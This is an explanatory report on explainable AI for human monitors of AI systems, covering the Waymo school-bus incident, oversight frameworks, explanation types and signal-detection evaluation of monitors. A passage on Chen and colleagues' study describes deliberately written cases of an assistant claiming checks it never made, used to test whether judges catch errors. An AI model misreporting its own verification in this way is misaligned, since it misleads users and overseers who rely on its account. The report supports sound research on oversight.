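# Designing explainable AI for human monitors: informativeness, interactivity and accessibility

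## Background: people who monitor AI systems and the explanations they receive

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that seeks to explain to people how or why an AI system produced an output. Some of these people are monitors, who watch an AI system as it works and can intervene in what it does. Designers of explanations for monitors must decide how much an explanation should tell them (informativeness), what they can ask of it and do with it (interactivity), and which monitors can understand it (accessibility).

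Remote assistance for driverless cars is one such job. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any moment, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). When a car's software encounters something ambiguous, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones, it sends a request to an agent. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. The agent can answer the question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. Agents do not steer or brake, and the car's software may reject their advice. They answer requests within seconds on average, according to a letter from Waymo's head of operations to Senator Edward Markey (McNamara, 2026).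 The agent then returns to a pool to wait for the next car. Waymo judges agents on correctness and handling time.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent an agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the incident by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It does not explain the wrong answer. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information, and cited the case as a reason to doubt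 the industry's assurance that cars ignore dangerous advice.

The prompt was only a partial explanation. The agent could tell from its wording what the software was unsure about, but not that answering "No" would send the car past the bus.

### Human oversight while a system runs

"Monitor" is used broadly here, so a Waymo agent counts as one while a request is open. Waymo would object to the word, since McNamara stresses that agents do not watch cars continuously and respond only to requests. Researchers, however, define oversight more broadly. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, where a working group chose almost the same arrangement as its example of oversight. In that example, a remote person is responsible for a fleet without monitoring it continuously, and the vehicles escalate critical situations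 to that person.

The same seminar led to a cross-disciplinary framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight of an AI system as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe. The word "deliberate" excludes a bystander who happens to notice a fault, because an organisation has to assign the oversight role and train the person who fills it.

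Oversight in this sense can happen on several timescales. Take a hospital program that looks for bleeding in head scans, one of the framework's own examples. A radiologist who corrects the program's report on one patient exercises real-time oversight. A designer who notices over many patients that the program's accuracy is drifting, and retrains it, works at what the framework calls the systemic layer. Above both sits a compliance layer, where officers enforce regulations and contracts. Oversight while a system runs is the real-time kind, and it is the kind at issue here. (Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems during their use.)

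Real-time oversight is a loop in which the monitor gathers information, assesses the risk, and either intervenes or leaves the system alone, after which new information comes in. Intervening means changing what the system does, for example by rejecting or correcting an output, pausing the system or taking over. Gaube and colleagues treat the first part of the loop as a signal detection task, in which the monitor collects cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify intervening. This can fail if a cue never reaches the monitor, or if the monitor overlooks it or misjudges what it means. Explanations can help with the first and last of these problems. The framework lists them with logs, uncertainty estimates and alerts among the signals that make cues available, and adds that explanatory tools can clarify why a cue matters. In Austin, the decisive cues were the flashing lights and the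 stop arms. The published facts do not show whether the agent failed to see them or misread them.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Monitors need more than information. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective oversight requires four things of a person, which together are also sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

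Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone whose stop button does not work. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option. Waymo's agents have limited causal power because the software can discard their advice.

Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation in which the monitor has to decide. It includes knowing what the system is doing, what state it is in, what the risks are, which interventions exist, what each would lead to, and which of those results would be best.

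A monitor has self-control if they can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion, intoxication or boredom can take this ability away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders.

Finally, monitors have fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks, with due regard for other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could fully meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm. More ordinary pressures can also distort a monitor's intentions. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. A target for handling time could plausibly have the same effect if it outweighed the target for correctness.

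Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make the monitor morally responsible for reducing the risk. They therefore summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much a given job requires.

Explanations serve mainly epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues chart how sixteen factors help or hinder the four conditions for effective oversight. Training helps with all four, but "system understandability", which covers explanations of outputs, what-if analyses and log files, helps only with epistemic access. Better explanations can therefore improve oversight only so far, since they can't fix a broken stop button or keep a tired monitor alert. The chart also lists a system that the monitor can adapt as adding to both causal power and epistemic access, so an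 explanation through which the monitor can correct the system is partly a control.

### The main kinds of explanation

Here, an explanation is information that makes clear to a person how or why a system produced an output or action. Surveys classify explanations differently. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) groups them into four families, while *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) lists seven kinds. The hospital program illustrates the kinds a monitor is most likely to encounter. In the framework's example, the program highlights suspect regions of a scan and gives a probability of bleeding. Its other explanations below are hypothetical.

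Feature importance methods score each part of the input by its contribution to the output. On a scan, the scores might form a heat map. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) covers the two best-known methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP, which draws on game theory, scores a feature by taking a weighted average of how much the output changes when that feature is added to each possible combination of the other features. The scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour near a single case and takes the scores from that model. Importance scores are often unstable, according to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, and they can clash with human intuition.

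Explanations by example show the monitor other cases, such as earlier scans that the program scored the same way and that turned out to contain a bleed. *Comparables XAI* (2026) argues that such explanations are easier to understand than importance scores, plots and logical rules, which were developed mostly for engineers and data scientists and require a skill with graphs and numbers that many other people lack.

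A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the program would not have raised the alarm if the bright patch on the scan had been a third smaller. This shows the monitor how close the input was to getting a different output. It does not show what causes what in the world, as *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cautions when defining the term.

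Rules give the conditions under which the system produces a certain output. For example, the system might flag a scan if a patch is brighter than some value and lies against the skull. Some methods produce rules that describe the whole system, while others cover only one case and others similar to it. *CoAX* (2026) names decision sets and "anchors" as typical methods. A reader can check a short list of rules line by line, but a long list is too hard to follow to be a useful explanation.

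A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. It gives no reasons, so some might not call it an explanation, but it is included here because it directly helps a monitor decide whether to intervene, provided that it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten outputs marked 90% are correct. Sterz and colleagues describe a more elaborate related method, conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set holds a single answer, the system proceeds alone, and if it holds several, a person chooses among them.

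Generated text explains a system's output in ordinary sentences, and large language models now write much of it. Most people find it the easiest kind of explanation to read, but a program can produce a fluent and convincing paragraph that has little to do with how it reached its output. Researchers therefore distinguish an explanation's soundness (how truthfully each part describes the system) from its completeness (how much of the system's working it describes). A readable explanation can lack either.

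### Situation awareness, workload and overreliance

The person who receives an explanation has limited attention and other things to look at. The terms for describing this come from research on aviation and other automated work.

Situation awareness, a concept that the engineer Mica Endsley developed, means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. For the agent in Austin, this would have meant seeing the lights and stop arms, understanding that traffic had to remain stopped, and predicting that the car would start moving after a "No" answer. A monitor can perceive what is happening and still fail to predict what will happen next. All three steps are harder from a distance. The Dagstuhl group on autonomous driving asked that remote monitors receive context before taking over, including the vehicle's location, the reason for the request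 and the possible courses of action.

Workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to the person's capacity. It fluctuates in fleet supervision, where each request interrupts something else. Too little workload can be as harmful as too much, as with Sterz and colleagues' bored fleet supervisor. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) cites two standard questionnaires, the NASA-TLX for workload and the SART for situation awareness. Both rely on self-ratings, which is a weakness especially for the SART, because a monitor who has missed something does not know it and may report excellent awareness.

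Overreliance is accepting the system's output when it is wrong. A common source is automation bias, the habit of relying on the output instead of checking for oneself. Sterz and colleagues point out that this habit is partly rational. When a system hardly ever fails, it makes sense to attend to something else, and after a long period without bad consequences this becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier research, in which people misjudged a system's competence or stopped verifying its outputs, and oversight became merely procedural.

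The opposite error is to override a system that is right. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the old worry about automation as a trade-off between automation bias and people doing everything themselves. The Austin case resembles a wrongful override more than automation bias, because the car had correctly stopped and the human agent's input made things worse. An explanation that only taught monitors to be suspicious of AI would not have helped that agent.

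### Where the three requirements come from

The goals of informativeness, interactivity and accessibility come from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a widely used survey of about 400 works by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019). They found little agreement on what explanations are for, and sorted the stated purposes into nine goals, each with a main audience: trustworthiness, causality, transferability, informativeness, confidence, fairness, accessibility, interactivity and privacy awareness. The table gives their entries for these three goals, with the number of works they list under each.

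| Goal | What Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mean by it | Main audience | Works listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | The model gives enough information about the problem it is solving for users to relate its solution to their own decision and avoid misconceptions | All | More than 100 |
| Accessibility | Explanations let end users take more part in improving and developing a model, and ease the burden on non-technical people | Product owners, managers, users affected by the model's decisions | 31 |
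| Interactivity | Users can interact with the model and tweak it | Domain experts, users affected by the model's decisions | 8 |

The survey does not list monitors as a separate audience for any of the nine goals. This is a gap by the survey's own standard, because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define a system as explainable if the details or reasons it gives make its functioning clear to a given audience. Some monitors fit an existing category, such as the radiologist, who is a domain expert. But *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* observes that oversight usually falls either to domain experts or to people trained specifically to detect AI failures, and the second group has no obvious place in the table. Neither does a Waymo agent, who does not own the product or ride in the car.

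The three terms therefore need some adjustment. Informativeness will mean how much relevant information an explanation gives the monitor for deciding whether to intervene, so a long explanation can be less informative than a short one. This definition builds on the survey's remark that the problem a model solves is not the problem its user faces. The program computes a probability of bleeding, but the radiologist has to decide whether to overrule it.

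Interactivity here means how far the monitor can question, explore or correct the system through its explanations, which is close to the survey's meaning. Rewinding the camera pictures is a limited form of exploring, and proposing a path is almost a form of correcting.

Accessibility moves furthest from its original sense. In the survey it concerns taking part in a model's development, but here it means how well the people who hold the job can perceive, read and use an explanation, whatever their training or disabilities. Employers already make decisions that depend on this. According to McNamara, Waymo's applicants have to pass a test for colour blindness. The robotaxi company Motional told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that it employs a few remote operators whose physical disabilities prevent them from getting a driving licence. Better design could remove some of these barriers,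 for instance by never using colour alone to mark a hazard on the three-dimensional drawing. Others would be harder to remove, since the agent also has to read traffic signals in the camera pictures.

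## What a monitor must understand, and how to test it

Explaining a system to its monitor is worth the effort only if it leads to better interventions. The usual case that it does is an argument with five premises:

1. The explanation is accurate.
2. The monitor reads it.
3. Reading it improves the monitor's understanding of the system.
4. A monitor who understands the system better spots more of its errors.
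5. A monitor who spots an error makes the right intervention.

Each premise is plausible, but the argument depends on all five. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third of cases.

"Understanding" here means being able to predict what the system will do and where it will fail. Stumpf, Teso and Daly describe three levels of explanation in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar. The levels correspond to the steps of situation awareness and cover what the system did, why it did it, and what it will do next or would do in a similar case. Monitors rarely need to know in detail how a system works internally. To find out what they do need to know, designers can list the decisions a job involves and the information each one requires.

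### Accuracy and attention

A system can describe checks that it never made. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) deliberately wrote such descriptions. In one of their 19 tasks, a user asks for a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The assistant recommends one that is too expensive, and says it re-examined the evidence on price and confirmed that the restaurant fits the budget. Five language models acted as judges. They caught 99.3% of wrong recommendations when they saw no description of the checks, and 100% when they saw the most detailed one. However, they could always see a customer review that exposed the error. A monitor who has only the system's own account would lack that evidence, and people may react differently from language models.

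Developers can test an explanation's accuracy without users. Stumpf and colleagues suggest altering whatever the explanation presents as important and checking whether the output changes. If a hospital program highlights a patch on a scan as its reason for suspecting a bleed, covering the patch should lower the program's estimated probability of one. They also recommend checking that similar inputs with the same output get similar explanations.

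An explanation can help without describing how the system works. In a talk at the seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI treated explanations as arguments for a conclusion, which need not match how the system reached it. A monitor who can check each step of such an argument can judge the output, but the argument is less useful for predicting where the system will fail next.

Monitors also have to read the explanation, and many people barely look at it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), online participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then chose again. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. In 45% of cases, people spent less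 than five seconds on the explanation.

The results suggest that this was not carelessness. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, against 67% for those that took over twenty, perhaps because hard cases take longer. Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well and that people could solve many cases at a glance.

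However, the AI was right about 73% of the time, so participants would have done equally well by accepting every suggestion. They also spent 46% less time on the second choice when the AI agreed with their first. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means people give explanations the least attention when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

### From explanation to understanding and control

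In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested whether people can learn how a system works, and whether this helps them control it. They built an internet radio that chose songs by machine learning. Listeners could correct it by rating songs, by saying why a song was a bad choice, or by adding rules such as a ban on music from the 1980s. All 62 participants got a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. For 30 of them, the researcher spent another 15 minutes explaining how the radio worked, including how it judged that two artists were similar. Participants then used the radio as they liked and returned on the fifth day.

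The test of understanding had six multiple-choice questions. Each gave a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants gained points for right answers and lost points for wrong ones, and the more confident they were, the more points they gained or lost. Scores could range from −24 to +24. The group with the longer tutorial scored higher on both the first and the fifth day, and the result was nearly identical without the weighting for confidence. Neither group's average changed significantly between those days, so using the radio did not teach people how it worked.

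It did make the untrained group more confident. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, while the trained group ended at 5.3. Anyone relying on the fifth-day self-ratings would have concluded that the extra tutorial made no difference.

The study therefore supports the premise that explanations can improve understanding, at least when a person gives them before the work begins. It does not show whether an explanation on a screen does the same in the middle of a shift.

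The evidence on control is weaker. There is no correct playlist, so Kulesza and colleagues asked participants whether adjusting the radio had been worth the effort and how satisfied they were with its choices. Participants' understanding of the radio predicted neither answer. Improvement in their understanding since the first day predicted whether they found the effort worthwhile, but explained only 7% of the variation. It explained only 6% of the variation in satisfaction, a result close to statistical significance.

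In the trained group, people whose understanding improved more also made more adjustments. There was no such relationship in the untrained group, which Kulesza and colleagues took as evidence that understanding led to better control and not the reverse. But the reverse is still possible, because the tutorial may have enabled trained participants to learn from their adjustments.

### Spotting errors: a worked example

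A monitor who understands a system should be better at telling its right outputs from its wrong ones. Counting the monitor's correct decisions is a poor test of this. In an invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations, 75 correct and 25 wrong. A monitor accepts or rejects each one using a plain display, then does the same for an equivalent set using a richer display.

| | Plain display | Richer display |
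|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 75) | 60 | 69 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 25) | 15 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 84% |
| Hit rate | 60% | 60% |
| Correct rejection rate | 80% | 92% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.10 | 1.66 |
| Bias (c) | 0.29 | 0.58 |

Accuracy rises by nine points, but the monitor catches no more errors. The last four rows come from signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) recommends for studying oversight. The "signal" is an error by the system. The hit rate (H) is the share of wrong recommendations that the monitor rejects, and the false alarm rate (F) is the share of correct ones that the monitor rejects. The correct rejection rate (1 − F) is the share of correct recommendations that the monitor accepts. The name is confusing because the monitor is rejecting the idea that the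 recommendation is wrong, not the recommendation itself.

Sensitivity is how well the monitor tells wrong recommendations from correct ones. Bias is how readily the monitor rejects, whatever the recommendation:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With the plain display, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d′ is about 1.10. With the richer display, F falls to 0.08 and z(F) is −1.405, so d′ rises to 1.66. The richer display also doubles c, which is positive when the monitor leans towards accepting.

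The richer display made the monitor better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, but also more reluctant to reject any, so the only improvement was that the monitor accepted more good recommendations. If c had stayed at 0.29, the same sensitivity would have let the monitor catch about 18 of the 25 errors, with about 10 false alarms instead of 6. Accuracy would have been 83%, slightly lower than it actually was with the richer display, even though the monitor would have caught more errors.

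The hit rate matters most, because a monitor's job is to stop errors. But someone who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%, so the hit rate should be measured at a false alarm rate that is acceptable for the job. Sensitivity is better for comparing two displays, because it measures how well the monitor distinguishes correct recommendations from wrong ones, separately from how cautious the monitor is. Accuracy is the least useful of these measures, because a person who accepted all 100 recommendations without looking would score 75%, the same as the monitor with the plain display.

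How cautious should a monitor be? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold:

β = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (stakes of a correct output ÷ stakes of a wrong one)

The monitor should reject a recommendation once the evidence is β times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a correct one. β depends on the stakes, meaning the value of handling an output properly plus the loss from mishandling it. In the example, β is 3 when the stakes are equal and falls to one third when a wrong recommendation has nine times the stakes of a correct one. With the richer display, a monitor using the lower β would catch about 23 of the 25 errors and wrongly reject about 33 of the 75 correct recommendations. Accuracy would drop to 66%, but the total loss from mistakes would be half that in the table.

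Experiments that reward accuracy can therefore favour the wrong bias. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking similarly and finds that a bias towards accepting advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can reduce it when the person is more accurate.

Explanations can shift the bias without changing sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, and others had various kinds of help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present. The shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation and uncertainty cues (c fell by 0.34, compared with 0.19 for a recommendation alone).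 People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those without help, but took 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for those who saw only a recommendation.

The signal in that experiment was a theme, not an AI error, so the results bear only indirectly on oversight. One still relates to the premise that understanding helps people spot errors: participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, which is a rather strong conclusion to draw from a study of lay people.

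The language models that Chen and colleagues tested shifted the other way. As descriptions of the assistant's checks grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, while two Anthropic models hardly changed. Some of the false alarms occurred because some reviews did not show which restaurant they were about. Adding the names reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them. The models caught nearly every error throughout, so measuring only the hit rate would have missed the false alarms.

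### From spotting an error to the right intervention

The last premise fails if the stop button is broken, and Gaube and colleagues list less obvious ways it can fail. The monitor may lack the authority or skill to act, or may judge that intervening would take too much effort or cause too much delay. When they applied their framework to an AI system for hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers, since each could notice a problem and leave it to the other.

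The monitor may also choose the wrong intervention. A radiologist may notice that a program has misread a scan but not know what the scan shows, and so replace one wrong diagnosis with another. Stopping the system can also be wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts holding or cancelling work as a false alarm if no written rule has been broken, and says the person should instead raise the matter with whoever has the right to decide. A good test therefore records what monitors did about an error as well as whether they noticed it.

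### Experiments on the whole chain

Many experiments measure only how well people perform with AI help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

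The result did depend on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). For example, in one set of experiments, people scored 81% at classifying birds, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

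This is awkward for human oversight because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, organisations often introduce AI to overcome the imperfections of human experts and then ask the same experts to oversee it.

The meta-analysis counts against assuming that an added explanation will help monitors, but it does not show that explanations are useless to them. Results varied widely, and experiments with and without explanations also differed in other ways. Most importantly, we can't tell from overall performance whether people caught more errors, for the same reason that we can't tell from accuracy in the worked example.

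Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the same studies and proposed that a lack of feedback could explain the disappointing result. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both, the pair tended to do better (g = 0.30), though this estimate rests on 24 results and its interval includes zero. Plausibly, people can't learn which explanations accompany errors if nobody tells them when an error has occurred. However, no experiment varied the feedback itself, so this remains a hypothesis. Monitors may never find out whether an output they accepted was wrong, but practice on past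 cases with known answers could give them this feedback.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published a new meta-analysis in which AI agents find and read the studies. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, and the overall pattern is the same. People with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever is better, the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that allow the comparison). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This finding is exploratory, and the gains need not come from catching errors. If the AI is better than the person, an explanation that merely persuades the person to accept more of its output will also improve results.

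Measuring people's recovery from AI errors separately from their accuracy can help, as in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). In its visual reasoning task, most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's prediction, and the kinds of additional support did not differ significantly. Showing predicted probabilities had the best average on both measures, but the difference could be due to chance.

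### Measuring satisfaction, confidence, understanding and intervention

Researchers often measure one outcome of an explanation and draw conclusions about another. Four need separating.

Satisfaction is how much monitors like an explanation. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, which they often write themselves. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, reviewed 65 user studies and found that only 26 measured how useful or satisfying people found the explanation itself. They also found that only one of the 15 satisfaction questionnaires had been validated, meaning checked to confirm that it measures what it is meant to. They recommend Hoffman's Explanation Satisfaction Scale, but a monitor can give an explanation a high score on it without having understood anything.

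Confidence is how sure monitors are that they understand the system, or that a particular decision is right. Self-report is appropriate here, and researchers ask people to rate statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave." The ratings are most useful alongside a test of actual understanding, because a gap between the two reveals overconfidence, as it did with the untrained radio listeners.

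Testing a monitor's understanding requires questions with right answers. A researcher can show monitors a new case and ask what the system will do, what would change its output, or whether it is likely to fail. For fast-moving work, the researcher can use the situation awareness global assessment technique, which involves freezing a simulation and asking the operator what is happening and what will happen next. Stumpf and colleagues advise testing people before and after they receive explanations, and analysing each question separately, because questions differ in difficulty and a total score can hide a specific misunderstanding.

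Researchers can tell whether monitors intervene correctly only by testing them on cases with known answers. A common measure is the switch rate, or how often people abandon their own first answer for the system's. This measures reliance, since switching to a wrong answer counts the same as switching to a right one. To measure correct intervention, researchers have to separate the cases where the system was right from those where it was wrong, and count hits and false alarms.

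A test also needs enough errors. For a study of medical images, Stumpf and colleagues suggest using 20 images with three mistakes, because more might destroy the participants' trust. But with three mistakes, each person's hit rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Rates of 0% and 100% also make d′ infinite unless the researcher corrects for them, for example by adding half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors. Even with the 25 errors in the worked example, a measured hit rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 77%. Researchers can add more errors, but the hit rate may then overstate how many errors the same person would catch at work, because the formula for β implies that a sensible monitor rejects more readily when errors are common.

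## Informativeness: what it is and how to measure it

An explanation can be long, sound and complete and still not help the monitor decide whether to intervene, so these properties are not enough to make it informative.

Suppose the hospital program flags a patch near the edge of a scan. Its maker could show the radiologist all the millions of numbers behind the program's score. This explanation would be perfectly sound, because every part of it would be true of the program, and perfectly complete, because it would leave nothing out, but the radiologist could not use it. A short note would be more informative: "Patient moved; the program often misreads movement as bleeding." The note omits almost everything about how the program works, but it gives the radiologist a reason to doubt this alarm.

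### More words and more facts

Longer explanations can make people more confident without informing them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one, and others with only a sentence of about nine words stating the answer and the model's confidence in it.

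People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, length shifted their bias but did not change their sensitivity. The researchers measured sensitivity as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single-sentence explanations.

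The models' internal confidence, which participants never saw, scored higher on the same measure, between 0.75 and 0.78. In that experiment, the researchers varied the expressions of doubt regardless of the model's real confidence. When they re-analysed only the cases where the two matched, participants were better at judging the answers. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, and newer ones may give better explanations, but the effect of length depends on readers as much as on models.

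Making an explanation more complete can also lengthen it without making it more informative. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) worked with a logical reasoning system that detects events such as illegal fishing. They removed different kinds of detail from its explanations and asked people to compare the results. One explanation of a heatwave warning included the fact that 35 degrees Celsius is greater than 24 and 25. The system had used this fact, but about three quarters of the people who judged that kind of detail said it added nothing.

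Other details were welcome. A defence expert in the same study liked a footnote that defined "illegal fishing activities", because an activity can meet the legal definition without involving any fish. Blom and colleagues analysed answers from 111 members of the public, who generally preferred more detail, though not the fullest version, which was repetitive. The study measured only what people liked, so it can't show which details would have improved their decisions.

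Soundness is harder to give up than length or completeness, but an unsound explanation can still inform. For example, "The program flags bright patches that touch the skull" might oversimplify how the program works but still predict most of its alarms. Simple rules like this are risky because they fit typical cases best, and programs often make errors in unusual ones.

### Soundness and completeness in a music recommender

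*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrowed the terms soundness and completeness from logic and tested how each affects understanding. An explanation is less sound if it describes a simpler model than the one the system uses, and less complete if it describes only part of the system.

The researchers, several of whom had also run the internet radio experiment, built a new music recommender with two stages. It first found the 15 listeners on the music site Last.fm whose tastes best matched the participant's, and picked artists those listeners often played. Then 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, voted on songs by those artists. The 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, each listened to up to eight recommended songs, with paper sheets that explained the recommendations. After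 every song, a researcher asked the participant why they thought the system had chosen it.

There were four versions of the sheets, with four or five participants for each.

| Soundness / completeness | How the sheets explained the choice of song | What else they contained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | A sample of the 100 trees | Overview of the whole process, confidence score, all 15 similar listeners | Three of the top four scores, most trust |
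| Medium / medium | One tree that approximated the 100 | Confidence score, 10 similar listeners | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High / low | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 similar listeners | Some of the worst scores |
| Low / high | A single feature, such as loudness | Overview, confidence score, all 15 similar listeners | Second-highest average score, three lowest trust ratings |

The researchers scored each participant's understanding by counting correct statements about the recommender, subtracting incorrect ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. For example, a participant was correct to say that the system had chosen a song based on a combination of features, but incorrect to say that it had considered the singer's tone of voice. The highest score was 8.4.

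Only people with the fullest sheets correctly described how the system chose songs, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected those sheets to overload people and the medium ones to be the "sweet spot". The detail about the trees wasn't enough by itself, because people with the high-soundness, low-completeness sheets had it too and did badly. Completeness seems to have given people with the fullest sheets the context to make sense of that detail. Half of those who consulted the overview described the process correctly, a larger share than for any other sheet.

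The researchers also suspected that complicated sheets drew attention away from the rest. They report that participants with high-soundness sheets looked at the overview 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 for those with low-soundness sheets. However, half of the high-soundness participants never received the overview, and if the average includes them, it doesn't measure attention. The evidence that the detailed sheets left people with questions is better. Participants who had them expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail 7.0 times on average, compared with 3.3 for everyone else.

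According to the paper's abstract, very low soundness increased mental demand and reduced trust. The results support the claim about trust. One participant could not understand why the sheets kept listing loudness but never energy "or like, anything else". People with these sheets also doubted that the sheets were complete, although they were.

The claim about mental demand is weaker. The results section gives no separate figures for it. The low-soundness group rated the benefits of the explanations highest relative to their costs, which included mental demand. The paper's closing diagram links many of the costs to sheets that were sound but incomplete.

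A study of 17 music listeners can't establish the size of any effect, since one or two unusual people could change a group's result. The participants also had plenty of time, while a monitor such as a Waymo agent has seconds, and the question after every song pushed them to study the sheets. The scoring measured how well they knew the way the recommender worked, not whether they could spot its mistakes. The researchers found no sign that the confidence score helped, because only two participants ever mentioned it, but it could be the most useful item on the page for a monitor.

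The study does show that a fuller explanation need not overwhelm people and that a medium amount is not necessarily a safe compromise. It also found that every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have. This error would matter in oversight, because a radiologist who wrongly assumed that a program had considered the patient's history might defer to it for that reason.

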